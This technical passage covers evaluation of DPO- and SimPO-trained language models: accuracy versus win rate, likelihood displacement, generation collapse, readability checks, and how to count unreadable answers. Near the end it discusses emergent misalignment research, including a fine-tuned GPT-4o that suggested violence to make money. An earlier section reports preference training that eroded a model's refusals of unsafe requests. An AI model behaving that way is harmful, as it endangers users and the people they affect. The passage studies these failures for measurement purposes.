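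Tests on held-out pairs can also go wrong when software cuts long conversations at the end, which is where the two replies differ. Kirin found this problem in the second version. Of 8,000 test pairs, 649 had identical inputs, nearly all because of the cut, and Kirin had counted every tie as an error. Giving ties half credit raised accuracy from 56.5% to 60.6%. Teams should cut long conversations at the start instead, and count how many pairs are identical afterwards.

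Randomly assigning preference pairs to training and test is often not strict enough. A ranking of nine responses puts each response in eight pairs, so a model can memorize that a certain response usually won in training and score well on a test pair it has never seen. All pairs with the same prompt or from the same conversation should go on the same side of the split. The team should then search for near-duplicate prompts and check that the earlier fine-tuning didn't use the chosen responses from the test set.

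### Accuracy and win rate can part ways

A model that ranks held-out pairs more accurately may not write better answers, even when the test is clean and the labels are reliable. Chen and colleagues tracked ranking accuracy and win rate while training Pythia 2.8B with DPO, using GPT-4 to compare the model's responses to 500 prompts with the reference model's. Both measures rose early in training, but as the weights moved further from their starting values, accuracy kept rising while win rate fell. The loss on test pairs was also still falling, whereas it usually rises when a model overfits.

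They then varied the weight of the reference model's term in the loss from zero to twice its normal value. At 1.25 times the normal weight and above, accuracy and win rate moved in the same direction. This supports their conclusion that accuracy predicts win rate only when the trained model is close to the reference model, but the evidence comes from one model family and one data set.

*Ultra-DPO* (He, Guo and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern on HH-RLHF, with distance measured by KL divergence. DPO's accuracy on held-out pairs kept improving as KL grew, while its win rate against the starting model peaked and then declined. In a reinforcement learning run with a separate reward model, reward and win rate rose together over the whole range tested. Preference training therefore doesn't always cause this split, though the win rate in that run might have declined if it had gone further.

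So a team that picks the checkpoint with the best held-out accuracy may pick one whose writing is already getting worse. Zhang and Ranganath recommend choosing DPO checkpoints by win rate.

### The argument for win rate

Zhang and Ranganath argue that win rate is the only evaluation of a model that follows from preference data alone. They set two conditions for such an evaluation. First, when there is only one prompt, and the model and its opponent each have only one possible response, the model's score must rise with the probability that people prefer its response. Second, if a model behaves like model A 30% of the time and like model B 70% of the time, its score must be 30% of A's score plus 70% of B's. The same must hold for mixtures of prompts and of opponents.

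The proof uses the fact that any model is a mixture of models that each write a single response, and that prompts and opponents can be split up the same way. The second condition makes the overall score a weighted average over these simple cases, and the first determines the score in each case. The overall score is therefore the average of h(P), where P is the probability that people prefer the model's response to the opponent's and h is some increasing function. If h(P) = P, this is the ordinary win rate. Held-out accuracy violates the second condition because it doesn't account for how often the model writes each response.

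They also construct an example in which the model with the better DPO loss has the worse win rate. A prompt has three possible responses, and people prefer the first to the second 90% of the time and the second to the third 60% of the time.

| | First response | Second response | Third response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Model P | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Model Q | 0.8 | 0.001 | 0.199 |

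Zhang and Ranganath give P a loss of 0.51 and Q a loss of 0.78, with win rates of 0.54 and 0.67 against the starting model. These figures don't match the probabilities they state, which at β = 1 give losses of 0.69 and 0.86 and win rates of 0.51 and 0.78. In both sets of figures, P has the lower loss and Q has the higher win rate. Q usually writes the best response but has almost stopped writing the second-best, so it ranks the third-best above the second-best. This mistake accounts for more than a third of its loss.

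The example is stronger evidence against the loss than against accuracy. Of the three possible pairs, Q ranks two correctly and P ranks one, so Q, the better model, has the higher ranking accuracy. Both models have a reference-adjusted accuracy of two out of three.

DPO is meant to keep a model near its starting point, which could justify P's better loss, since P is much nearer than Q. That reason can't justify the result in another example from Zhang and Ranganath, where the model with the better loss (0.59 against 0.64) has both a slightly lower win rate and a slightly larger KL divergence.

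### Does the argument hold?

The proof is sound, but its conclusion depends on its conditions. Averaging in proportion to frequency means that rare failures barely lower a model's score. If 2% of a model's answers are dangerous, they can lower its win rate by at most two percentage points, however dangerous they are. A model also gets no credit in the average for giving varied answers when someone asks it the same thing ten times. A team that cares about rare harms or variety has good reason to reject the second condition.

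The choice of opponent can also change which of two models has the higher win rate. Suppose the Bradley–Terry model holds, X always writes answers that score 0, and Y writes answers that score +3 and −3 equally often. Against an opponent whose answers score 2, Y wins 37% of comparisons and X wins 12%. Against one whose answers score −2, X wins 88% and Y wins 63%. Zhang and Ranganath prove that under Bradley–Terry the best possible model is the same for every opponent, but their result doesn't determine how to rank two imperfect models.

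The choice of the function h also matters. If h converts each probability to log-odds, X and Y tie against both opponents because their average scores are equal. Preference data alone don't determine which h to use.

Win rate also requires preferences about text the model has just written, which a fixed data set doesn't contain. The team has to get them from people or an automated judge, and either can be wrong. The argument is a convincing reason not to substitute held-out accuracy for a test of the model's writing, but a less convincing reason to report win rate alone.

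### A correct ranking from a model that writes gibberish

Zhang and Ranganath describe a model that ranks two responses correctly but puts most of its probability on a third, much worse one. The held-out test would detect little of this problem. In an invented example, a policy gives the chosen response to a prompt a probability of 0.001, the rejected response 0.00001 and a string of gibberish 0.9. The chosen response is 100 times as likely as the rejected one, a lead of 4.6 nats, so the policy ranks the pair correctly.

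Suppose the starting model gave the two responses probabilities of 0.002 and 0.001. The reference-adjusted margin is then +3.9, so that ranking is also correct, as is the length-normalized ranking if the responses are equally long. At β = 0.1, the loss has fallen from 0.69 to 0.52. Tracking the chosen response's likelihood would hardly help, because it has dropped by only 0.7 nats, less than in the pair at the start of this section. On a test set of such pairs, the policy would have 100% accuracy, even though about nine in ten of the responses it wrote would be gibberish.

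## Checking that the trained model still writes readable text

BramVanroy (2024) asked other users of Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, for help with a DPO run. The chosen responses came from GPT-4 Turbo and the rejected ones from a weaker model. Training had gone very well by the usual metrics, with a validation loss of 0.013 and a reward accuracy (another name for reference-adjusted accuracy) of 0.995. But after a token or two, the model's answers often turned into endless repetitions of `/*****/`.

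The loss gives some idea of how far training had separated the chosen responses from the rejected ones. With β at 0.01, a loss of 0.013 requires an average margin of at least 430 nats between them. But a model with that margin can still put most of its probability on gibberish, as the invented policy at the end of the previous section does.

BramVanroy cut the learning rate to a fifth, dropped one of the two data sets and shortened the inputs. These changes seemed to work at first, but the model still wrote the same string on some prompts.

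### Kinds of degenerate output

Degenerate output takes several forms:

- Loops on one token or phrase. *Jais 3*, a 2026 report on a family of Arabic-centred models, describes "doom loops" that continue until the model runs out of output budget. Each repetition makes the next one more likely, and low sampling temperatures make loops more frequent. (*Jais 3* (2026) also describes a treatment, covered below.)
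- Forms of one word, such as "collision", "collisions" and "colliding", over and over.
- Strings of unrelated words, with little or no repetition.
- Empty or unending answers. The model produces the end-of-text token at once, or never.
- Broken chat format. A chat model uses special markers to separate the speakers' turns. A damaged model may leave out the marker that ends its own turn and go on to write the user's next message. Evaluation software that formats the prompt wrongly can cause the same symptom, so it's worth running the starting model through the same code first.

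A model has reached generation collapse when most of its sampled outputs are degenerate.

### Lost probability has to go somewhere

These failures begin with likelihood displacement, in which the chosen response becomes less likely during training. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) gives an example with three possible responses. The reference model gives A a probability of 0.4, and B and C 0.3 each. Training on one pair, with B chosen over A, can lower the probability of both and raise that of C, which wasn't in the pair. If A fell to 0.1 and B to 0.2, for instance, the model would have learned to favor B over A, but it would write C 70% of the time.

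In *3D-Properties*, Yan, Miao and colleagues (2024) observed this in a small network with four prompts and ten possible responses. The chosen responses became more likely early in DPO training and less likely later, while the two responses that appeared in no pair became more likely. Their explanation is less convincing than the simulation. They argue that the gradient on the rejected response grows very large as its probability nears zero. This is true of gradients with respect to probabilities, but DPO's gradients with respect to the two log-probabilities are always equal in size.

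Displacement is often harmless. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call it benign when probability shifts to responses as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic when it shifts to much worse ones. In one experiment, they used DPO on a single prompt to train OLMo 1B to prefer the one-token answer "No" to "Never". The probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as little as 0.01, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most.

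They then trained Llama 3 8B Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, using pairs of its own responses. Both responses were refusals for over 70% of the prompts. The model's refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, because probability moved from the chosen refusals to answers that complied. Those answers could be fluent, so a check for readable text would not have caught the problem.

### Why the chosen response falls too

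Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, derived what one small DPO step does to each response. Let g₊ be the gradient of the chosen response's log-probability, meaning the direction in which to change the weights to raise it fastest, and let g₋ be the same for the rejected response. Then

change in log π(chosen) ≈ C · (‖g₊‖² − g₊·g₋)

change in log π(rejected) ≈ C · (g₊·g₋ − ‖g₋‖²),

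where C is a positive number and the inner product g₊·g₋ measures how far the two directions overlap. Suppose ‖g₊‖² is 4, ‖g₋‖² is 9 and the inner product is 5. The chosen response then changes by −C and the rejected one by −4C. The margin has grown by 3C, so the loss improves, but both responses are less likely. With an inner product below 4, the chosen response would have risen.

Shared wording increases the overlap. Yuan and colleagues trained GPT-2 to label the sentiment of tweets. When the responses were "Positive." and "Negative.", the chosen one became more likely. When both ended in the same words, such as "sentiment based on my judgement", the chosen one became less likely, and longer shared endings lowered its probability further. Lowering the probability of the ending in the rejected response also lowers it in the chosen one. The formula is only approximate, and it wrongly predicted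 that the chosen response would become more likely in the runs with shared endings.

Razin and colleagues agree that pairs of similar responses cause displacement, but they found that the number of differing words or characters predicted it poorly. A similarity score computed from the model's hidden states, its internal representations of the text, correctly ranked groups of pairs by how far the probability of their chosen responses fell. They also found displacement with one-token answers, where Yuan and colleagues' theory predicts none. The theory may fail there because it treats the hidden states as fixed. It isn't clear that similarity explains BramVanroy's run, in which the responses were easy to tell apart.

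### Squeezing towards tokens the model already favours

An effect that researchers call squeezing also helps determine where the lost probability goes. A model gives every token a score, called a logit, and converts the logits to probabilities that sum to one. Suppose three tokens have probabilities of 0.70, 0.29 and 0.01, and training pushes down the third. A gradient step on the logits lowers the third token's logit and raises the other two in proportion to their probabilities. After a step of size 1, the probabilities are about 0.78, 0.22 and 0.002. The most likely token has gained probability, and the second has lost about a quarter of its own even though training didn't push it down directly.

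Mouiche and Bahi (2026), in *Gradient-Gated DPO*, measured squeezing in Pythia 410M, trained with DPO on HH-RLHF. Log-likelihood fell by 11.9 nats for the chosen responses and 26.4 for the rejected ones, while it rose by 5.9 for the model's own top output. For unrelated responses, it fell by about as much as for the rejected ones. The effect varied greatly between models, and with LLaMA 7B the log-likelihood of the chosen responses fell by only 0.06 nats. According to *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), squeezing also makes models more likely to repeat themselves.

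DPO can also affect where answers end. In *TD-DPO*, Lai, Lai and colleagues (2026) trained chat models to stop agreeing with mistakes in dialogues with autistic children. DPO shifted the probability of the end-of-text token and changed the probabilities of tokens that the preferred and rejected responses shared. Both changes correlated with overlong and repetitive output. These models had already had chat training and further fine-tuning, so the problem isn't confined to base models.

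Squeezing can explain a loop on a phrase to which the starting model already gave a high probability, but it is a poor explanation for `/*****/`, because almost no model would give that string a high probability in an ordinary answer.

### A shift shared by every response

In *ECHO*, Li, Javanmardi and colleagues (2026) found a mechanism that can promote such tokens. In their main experiment, they trained Llama 2 7B on 5,383 lists, each with four responses to a driving situation ranked by the severity of the physical consequences. Their loss scored each response by its average log-probability per token and used no reference model. After 504 steps, or three passes through the data, the model ranked the best response first in 99.5% of 600 unseen lists. But 96% of its samples were degenerate, and almost all of these repeated the token "textt". This token had gained 89% of the probability that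 training took away from other tokens.

The cause was in the final hidden state, a list of numbers from which the model computes the logits at each position. Li and colleagues compared these states before and after training and found that the states had shifted by nearly the same vector at every position and for every prompt, in both chosen and rejected responses. They call the average shift the common-mode offset.

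Adding the same vector at every position raises the logits of certain tokens throughout the text. If a junk token such as "textt" gains enough, every ordinary word becomes less likely. The log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses then fall by similar amounts, and the loss depends only on the difference between them, which barely changes. In four collapsing runs, the vector alone lowered log-probabilities by 15 to 65 nats per token but changed the gap between chosen and rejected responses by only 0.2 to 2.7.

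Four interventions tested whether the offset causes the collapse:

- Li and colleagues added only the offset to the untrained model's hidden states. This made the runaway token the most likely one at nearly every position in the rejected responses. Adding only the rest of the movement rarely did.
- They subtracted the offset when computing the loss on rejected responses, so that training could no longer lower those responses' scores by enlarging it. In the main experiment, no token took over.
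- They added the offset to an untrained model while it wrote. The runaway token dominated on every held-out prompt, whereas random vectors of the same size had no such effect. When they removed the part of the offset that pointed at this token, the model collapsed onto a different one.
- They subtracted half of the offset's effect on the logits from the collapsed model. On 60 prompts, degenerate answers fell from 100% to 0%. Lowering only the runaway token's logit left 22% degenerate, because the next token in line took its place.

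Together, these results are strong evidence that the offset causes the collapse. Removing it made the model write normal text again, but the model still didn't use the answer format in the training data, so the training hadn't had its intended effect.

### When a token takes over

A rare token becomes the most likely next token only if the offset raises it by more than the top token's lead over it in the starting model. That lead was typically 17 to 39 nats. Li and colleagues call the ratio of the increase to this lead the dose. In 510 snapshots from training, no token ranked first at most positions while the median dose was below one. A dose above one doesn't guarantee collapse. For example, Llama 3.2 3B reached 2.75 and still wrote almost as fluently as before.

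Rare tokens with unusually large rows in the model's output matrix gain most from a given shift, which helps to explain why the winning token is so often an odd string. When Li and colleagues trained Mistral 7B, the winning token was `/*****/`. BramVanroy's model was also based on Mistral, so the same mechanism may have affected it. But nobody measured the offset in that run, which used DPO, and in *ECHO* DPO never raised the dose above one.

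Li and colleagues repeated the driving experiment with 17 base models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, and 14 of the models collapsed within six times the original number of steps. In 12 of these, a single token came to dominate the output. Qwen2.5 14B mostly cycled through forms of "collision", and Gemma 2 9B through forms of "crash". Of the three models that did not collapse, two, Phi-3-mini and Gemma 2 2B, were trained for only half as long.

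Their definition of collapse is broader than the one used here, because it includes any run in which one token captures most of the released probability, even if the samples look fine. In 11 of the 14 runs, most samples were degenerate. In the other three, repetition counts flagged between 8% and 22% of samples, though these models may have been failing in ways that repetition counts miss.

### Which losses cause it

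Li and colleagues also compared losses on UltraFeedback, a general collection of labelled responses. They explain the results by how far each loss keeps pushing the two responses in a pair apart. A logistic loss almost stops pushing once β times the margin reaches 5. For their per-token loss, with β at 0.12, that point is 5/0.12, or about 42 nats per token. DPO sums over the whole response, so with β at 0.1 and an average of 182 tokens, the point is 5/(0.1 × 182), or about 0.3 nats per token. SimPO averages per token but uses a larger β and a target margin, which puts the point at about 2.4 nats per token.

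| Loss and starting model | Push stops at (nats per token) | Degenerate samples | Wins against starting model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per-token ranking, Llama 2 7B | 42 | 99% | 25% |
| SimPO, Llama 2 7B | 2.4 | 0.7% | 7% |
| SimPO, Llama 2 7B, all weights trained, three times as long | 2.4 | 80% | 7% |
| SimPO, fine-tuned Llama 3 8B | 3.0 | 1.3% | 63% |
| SimPO, fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, three times as long | 3.0 | 0% | 34% |
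| DPO, Llama 2 7B | 0.3 | 3% | 68% |
| DPO, Llama 2 7B, three times as long | 0.3 | 1% | 66% |

The wins come from a reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, which scored one sample per model for each of 300 prompts. Adding a reference model to the per-token loss still left 99% of samples degenerate. This suggests that something other than the reference model keeps DPO from producing degenerate text.

The explanation based on how far a loss pushes is probably incomplete. Li and colleagues also ran DPO with β as low as 0.0003. By their formula, the push then continues to about 92 nats per token, but the dose still stayed below one.

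### Better ranking, worse writing

Across the 17 Llama 2 runs on UltraFeedback, the models that ranked held-out pairs more accurately won less often against the base model. The rank correlation was −0.78 with Skywork-Reward-V2 as judge and −0.79 with a second reward model, ArmoRM.

Much of the −0.78 correlation between accuracy and win rate comes from the difference between two groups of runs. Six runs, including all those with DPO, had accuracies of 63% to 66% and won 52% to 68% of prompts. The other eleven had accuracies of 67% to 76% and won 6% to 26%. Within the second group, the correlation is only about −0.3. So the overall correlation mostly reflects that some losses produce models that rank better but write worse, and it shouldn't be read as the effect of raising one model's accuracy.

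The runs that started from the fine-tuned Llama 3 are better evidence that accuracy and win rate can conflict within one method. With three times the training, SimPO's held-out accuracy rose from 67% to 75%, while its win rate fell from 63% to 34%. Chen et al. and He et al. saw DPO's accuracy and win rate diverge in the same way.

These results call for caution, partly because Li and colleagues ran additional seeds only for their main settings. Most of their runs also started from base models without instruction tuning, which is not how teams usually apply DPO or SimPO. Two reward models, rather than people, judged the outputs, and their scores can differ widely on broken text. For a per-token run with all weights trained, Skywork-Reward-V2 gave a win rate of 24% and ArmoRM gave 45%.

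### Checking a model's samples

The team comparing models A and B should sample answers to a few hundred varied prompts, because some faults appear only on certain prompts. It should use the settings planned for the main comparison, then repeat the check at temperature 0, where loops are more common. It also needs samples from the starting model, because that model may have faults of its own. *ECHO* reports that Llama 2's base model repeated itself on 27% of UltraFeedback prompts at temperature 0.

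Repetition is the easiest fault to count. One measure is the share of four-token sequences that have already appeared in the same answer. If an answer repeats a five-token phrase for 200 tokens, it contains 197 four-token sequences, only five of them distinct, so about 97% are repeats. Another measure, used by Lai and colleagues, is the share of two-token sequences that are distinct. Code, tables and song lyrics can score badly on both measures even when nothing is wrong with them, so comparing scores with those of the starting model's answers to the same prompts is more useful than applying a fixed cutoff.

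These counts can miss a model that cycles through forms of one word, which a count of word stems will catch. They also miss strings of unrelated words, so a low repetition count is no evidence of good writing. The first SimPO run in the table had 0.7% degenerate samples by the paper's count, which covers repetitive and nearly empty answers, but it won 7% of prompts because many of its answers were strings of unrelated words. The per-token run had 99% degenerate samples and won 25%. This difference doesn't show that repetitive text is better than strings of unrelated words, since the two runs won 3% and 6% under ArmoRM.

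The team should also record how many answers are nearly empty, how many hit the length limit, and how many end with the end-of-text token. Many answers at the limit may point to loops, but the limit may also be too low. A model can also write a good answer and then loop instead of stopping, which an evaluator will miss if they cut each answer to the expected length. Incoherent text can still pass this check if it ends at a normal length.

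Evaluators can detect word salad by scoring each of the trained model's answers with the starting model and taking the average negative log-probability per token. For the fine-tuned Llama 3 in *ECHO*, this average rose from 1.35 to 3.86 nats as SimPO training continued, which means a typical token's probability fell from about 1 in 4 to about 1 in 47. None of the later samples were degenerate by repetition count, so that check would have missed the change.

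Unusually low values can also indicate a problem. A loop is easy to predict once it has started, so it can get a lower value from the starting model than ordinary prose does. If the team looks only for high values, it will miss the loops. High values can also be harmless, for example when training has taught the model a new style or language.

A language model can also judge coherence. In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o score batches of answers from 0 to 1 for odd punctuation, repeated tokens and nonsense. A score for a whole batch can hide a few broken answers, so scoring answers one at a time is safer. The judge may still miss long answers that go wrong only near the end.

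Finally, someone should read a random sample of each model's answers in full, with the special markers visible. Reading is the only check that doesn't require guessing in advance what the fault will look like. But if 5% of a model's answers are broken, a reader of 50 random answers has about an 8% chance of seeing no broken ones. Reading is therefore good for finding collapse, but the automatic counts are better for estimating small failure rates.

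These checks take little enough compute to run during training. In the nine *ECHO* runs with snapshots every 50 steps, the runaway token went from being the top token at few positions to being the top token at most of them within 100 to 300 steps, so sampling 20 or 30 prompts every 100 steps would usually catch a similar collapse early. The offset may give more warning. In seven of the nine runs, the token that later took over was already among the eight that the offset raised most, in one case 1,200 steps beforehand. But Li and colleagues checked this only after the runs had finished, when they knew which token to look for, and the offset would be harder to use during a run.

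### Remedies and their limits

The fine-tuning that usually comes before preference training helps but does not fully solve the problem. Mouiche and Bahi found that an extended round of fine-tuning barely changed how far the log-probability of the chosen responses fell (12.2 nats instead of 11.9). In *ECHO*, no token took over when SimPO started from the fine-tuned Llama 3, but the writing still got worse with longer training. Fine-tuning had raised the starting model's lead over likely runaway tokens by at most 22%, which suggests that it mainly delays a takeover rather than preventing it.

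Another option is to add a loss term that rewards a high likelihood for the chosen response. In Yuan and colleagues' experiments, methods with such a term consistently made the chosen response more likely. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) reports that a similar term largely suppressed the fall under a length-normalized DPO, although it didn't test the same loss without the term. With Razin and colleagues' refusal data, the term stopped the refusal rate from dropping.

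*ECHO* found a limit to this remedy. After three times the usual training on the driving lists, a Llama 2 model with the likelihood term produced only 2% degenerate samples, but one rare token still held 71% of the released probability. Such a token can move to positions after the end of the answer, where the term has no effect. Two related methods produced 18% and 24% degenerate samples. One was the method from *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization*, which discourages changes in the total likelihood of the two responses.

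Choosing different pairs can work better than changing the loss. When Razin and colleagues kept only the 5% of refusal pairs whose responses were least similar by their hidden-state score, refusal rates rose more than with the likelihood term. The method requires discarding most of the pairs, because keeping more than about 15% of them brought the problem back. Yan and colleagues argue that displacement is milder when the pairs come from the model being trained. Using such pairs is not always enough, though, since Razin and colleagues' refusal pairs also came from the model itself.

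Some methods stop widening the gap between the chosen and rejected text once it is large enough. *Antislop* (2025), which trains models to avoid overused phrases, describes a loss that switches off when the chosen token leads the rejected one by a set amount. With this loss, Gemma 3 12B reached nearly 100% accuracy on its training preferences with little damage, while with DPO it began to degrade badly beyond 40% accuracy. Raising β to 1.0 reduced the damage from DPO but also made it less effective at suppressing the phrases. The task was narrow, with pairs that differed in a single token, so these figures may not carry over to whole answers.

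Mouiche and Bahi instead reduce how strongly training lowers the probability of rejected responses that are already very unlikely. On Pythia 410M, the log-probability of the chosen responses rose by about 1.2 nats with this change, compared with a fall of 11.9 nats without it. The resulting models won 52% to 69% of comparisons with versions trained without the change, but the comparisons used only 30 prompts, too few to establish the smaller leads.

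Preference training can also fix simple looping. *Solving LLM Repetition Problem in Production* (2025) reports that DPO on pairs of clean and repetitive answers worked against all three kinds of repetition in its system. *Jais 3* describes a short training stage that applies the loss from *Antislop* to examples of the model's own loops.

A shorter run is the simplest remedy. When Li and colleagues trained all the weights of Llama 2, the time of collapse depended on the learning rate summed over all steps. They used two runs to predict that a third would collapse between steps 200 and 300, and it collapsed at step 250. A lower learning rate would therefore delay a collapse but not prevent it if training went on long enough. The right stopping point depends on the model, and the margin can't be used to find it, because two OLMo models began to fail at very different margins.

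Li and colleagues' remedy is to hide the offset from the loss and penalize its size or its effect on the logits, usually with an added likelihood term. On the driving lists, this kept four base models from collapsing for up to three times the usual training. At most about 12% of samples were degenerate, and the models lost almost no ranking accuracy. At six times the usual training, OLMo 2 still ended up cycling through forms of one word. Hiding the offset without the penalties did not help enough on UltraFeedback, where the model trained this way won on only 20% of prompts.

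The full remedy won 65% there, against 64% for the likelihood term alone and 66% to 68% for ordinary DPO. So there is little reason yet to prefer it to DPO at its usual settings for ordinary preference pairs. It is more useful for losses that push the model much harder, such as those that rank whole lists. On the driving data, ranking whole lists taught the model the order of the rejected responses as well as the best answer.

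## Comparing conditions when some outputs are unreadable

Suppose model A, trained on human labels, passes the readability check on every test prompt, while model B, trained on a language model's labels, passes on only 60% of them. On the prompts where both answers are readable, a judge prefers B's answer 60% of the time. Which model wins depends on how the team treats the 40% of prompts where B's answer is unreadable.

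The 40% of B's answers that are broken are a result of the experiment rather than missing data. A and B started from the same checkpoint, so B's training probably broke them. Missing data is more like a questionnaire lost in the post, which had an answer on it and was usually lost for reasons unrelated to that answer. Where B's output is broken, there was never an answer whose quality anyone could measure.

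The prompts on which B gives readable answers are not a random sample either. Suppose every token B writes has a 0.2% chance of starting a loop. A 50-token answer then has about a 90% chance of finishing without one, and a 400-token answer about 45%. B's readable answers would come mostly from prompts that need only a short reply. Even on a single prompt, the readable answers would tend to be shorter than the ones that loop. The 60% win rate is too high if B is at its best in short answers and too low if it is at its best in long ones, and the team can't determine which from the readable pairs alone.

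### What each way of counting answers

| What the team does | Result for B | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Drops pairs with an unreadable answer | 60% | When both answers are readable, whose is better? |
| Counts unreadable answers as losses | 36% | How often does B give the better answer, over all prompts? |
| Reports readability and quality separately | 60% readable, 60% of readable pairs won | How often does B work, and how good is it when it does? |
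| Scores each model only on prompts where both are readable | Depends on the score | Which model scores higher on the same prompts? |
| Declares the comparison void | None | None until the team has rerun it |

Counting unreadable answers as losses gives a win rate of 0.6 × 0.6 = 36%. This is the right figure for a team that has to ship one of these two models, since nobody can use gibberish. The team should apply this rule itself rather than rely on the judge to do so, because a reward model gave a quarter of the wins to one of Li and colleagues' almost wholly degenerate runs.

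If A's outputs are sometimes unreadable too, B gets a win where only B's output is readable and half a win where neither is. Human raters may have a "both are bad" vote for the latter case. Suppose both outputs are readable on 55% of prompts, only A's on 35%, only B's on 5% and neither on 5%. If B wins 60% of the pairs where both are readable, its overall win rate is 33 + 5 + 2.5 = 40.5%.

Reporting readability and quality separately loses the least information and is a sensible default. But A can lead on one figure and B on the other, as here, so a reader who must choose between them still has to weigh the two figures.

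In a pairwise comparison, restricting the test to prompts where both models' outputs are readable is the same as dropping the pairs with a broken output. The two methods can give different results when each model gets its own score, such as an average from a reward model. If the team drops only B's broken answers, A's average covers all the prompts, while B's covers only the 60% it answered readably, which may be easier. Restricting both averages to the prompts that both models answered readably removes that mismatch, but the averages then don't measure performance on the excluded prompts.

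### Bounds on what B would have scored

The team may want to know how B would have done if all its text had been readable. B's wins on prompts where its output was readable make up 36% of all prompts. Its overall win rate would be 36% if it lost all the broken comparisons and 76% if it won them all. Dropping the broken comparisons amounts to assuming that B would have won 60% of them, the same share as elsewhere.

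The 36% figure is therefore both the actual win rate of the model the team has and the worst case for a model it doesn't have.

The distance between the bounds equals the share of pairs with an unreadable answer. If a model wins 60% of readable pairs but 40% of all pairs are unreadable, the range includes 50%, so we can't tell which model would have won. If only 5% were unreadable, the range would be 57% to 62%. At the same win rate, the lower bound stays above 50% as long as more than about 83% of pairs are readable. These bounds don't account for sampling error, which adds further uncertainty.

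If we also assume that B would have done no better on the broken prompts than on the others, the upper bound drops from 76% to 60%. This assumption is hard to defend in general, because B may break on difficult prompts, and A may also write poor answers to them.

### Patients who die before the measurement

Medical statisticians call this problem truncation by death. If a trial measures quality of life after a year, the outcome is undefined for patients who have died, and comparing only the survivors can be badly misleading.

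A drug can raise the average quality-of-life score among survivors without improving anyone's quality of life. Suppose 100 patients receive a new drug and 100 receive standard care. In each group, 60 patients would survive the year on either treatment and would score 70 on both. Another 30 in each group would survive only on standard care, with an average score of 55. After a year, the drug group has 60 survivors, who average 70, and the standard-care group has 90, who average (60 × 70 + 30 × 55) / 90 = 65. The drug group's average is 5 points higher only because the drug killed 30 patients whose low scores would have reduced it.

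In 2002, Constantine Frangakis and Donald Rubin proposed a general approach called principal stratification. It sorts patients by what would happen to them under each treatment: they would survive on either, only on the drug, only on standard care, or on neither. Only patients who would survive on either treatment have a defined quality of life under both, so the drug's effect on quality of life is defined only for them.

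Each patient gets only one treatment, so nobody can see which patients belong to the group that would survive on either. Random assignment makes the two arms alike on average, but identifying the effect on this group takes further assumptions. A common one is monotonicity, which here means that every patient who survives on the drug would also have survived on standard care. All 60 survivors on the drug then belong to the group, and their average of 70 is the group's average on the drug. The 90 survivors on standard care also include patients who would have died on the drug. To estimate the group's average on standard care, statisticians can assume that among survivors with the same age, disease stage and other recorded traits, those who would also have survived on the drug score the same as those who would not. They can then reweight the 90 to resemble the 60 in those traits. Without this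 second assumption, they can only compute bounds on the effect, by supposing that the group makes up the 60 highest-scoring or the 60 lowest-scoring of the 90.

A team comparing language models is better off because it can give every prompt to both models and see where both answers are readable. It can then estimate B's 60% win rate on those prompts without either assumption. It would need those assumptions, or similar ones, if each user saw only one model, as in a test on live traffic. Unlike a patient's survival, the readability of a model's answer to a prompt also varies from one sample to the next. The team could draw several answers per prompt to see whether B always fails on certain prompts or occasionally fails on all of them.

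Some statisticians object that the quality of life a dead patient would have had is not a meaningful quantity. The objection is weaker for models, because the team can retrain B to keep its outputs readable. But the retrained model's win rate may fall outside the 36% to 76% range, because those bounds hold B's existing readable answers fixed, and retraining would change those answers too.

### Coherence cut-offs in research on emergent misalignment

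Unreadable answers are a routine problem in research on emergent misalignment, which is harmful behaviour that spreads far beyond the narrow task on which a model was fine-tuned. For example, fine-tuning GPT-4o only on insecure code led it to suggest violence as a way to make money quickly. Researchers usually ask a fine-tuned model open-ended questions and have a judge model rate each answer from 0 to 100, separately for alignment with human values and for coherence. An answer counts as misaligned if its alignment score is below 30 and its coherence score is above a cut-off.

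The cut-off varies between papers. *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (Saxena, 2026) used 50, and *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (Haseeb and Tahir, 2026) used 70. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) used 50 and, in one variant, 99. In a typical judge prompt, 50 is the score for an answer that "kind of makes sense" but rambles. A cut-off of 99 keeps only answers that the judge finds almost flawless, so it can exclude many that a user would have understood.

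The denominator also varies between papers. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) gives the usual formula, which divides the number of misaligned answers by the number of scoreable ones, excluding refusals and answers with a coherence score below 50. Haseeb and Tahir divide by all answers.

Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on two harmless but odd data sets to test whether unusual data alone could cause misalignment. One consisted of unpopular aesthetic preferences and the other of correct answers with a scatological theme. Each fine-tuned model wrote 150 answers to each of eight questions, or 1,200 in all. The aesthetic model gave 918 coherent answers, 54 of them misaligned, and the scatological model gave 1,039, with 47 misaligned.

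The misalignment rates are 5.9% and 4.5% of coherent answers, but 4.5% and 3.9% of all 1,200 answers, so including the incoherent answers removes more than half of the gap. The order stays the same, but neither gap is clearly larger than chance would produce. The judge excluded 282 of the aesthetic model's answers, about five times as many as it found misaligned. If every excluded answer would have been misaligned had it been coherent, the rates would be 28.0% and 17.3%. That assumption is extreme, but it gives an idea of how uncertain the rates are.

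### How the order can reverse

In this invented example, the choice of denominator decides which condition appears worse.

| | Condition X | Condition Y |
|---|---|---|
| All answers | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Coherent answers | 1,900 | 1,000 |
| Misaligned answers | 114 | 80 |
| Misaligned, as a share of coherent answers | 6.0% | 8.0% |
| Misaligned, as a share of all answers | 5.7% | 4.0% |

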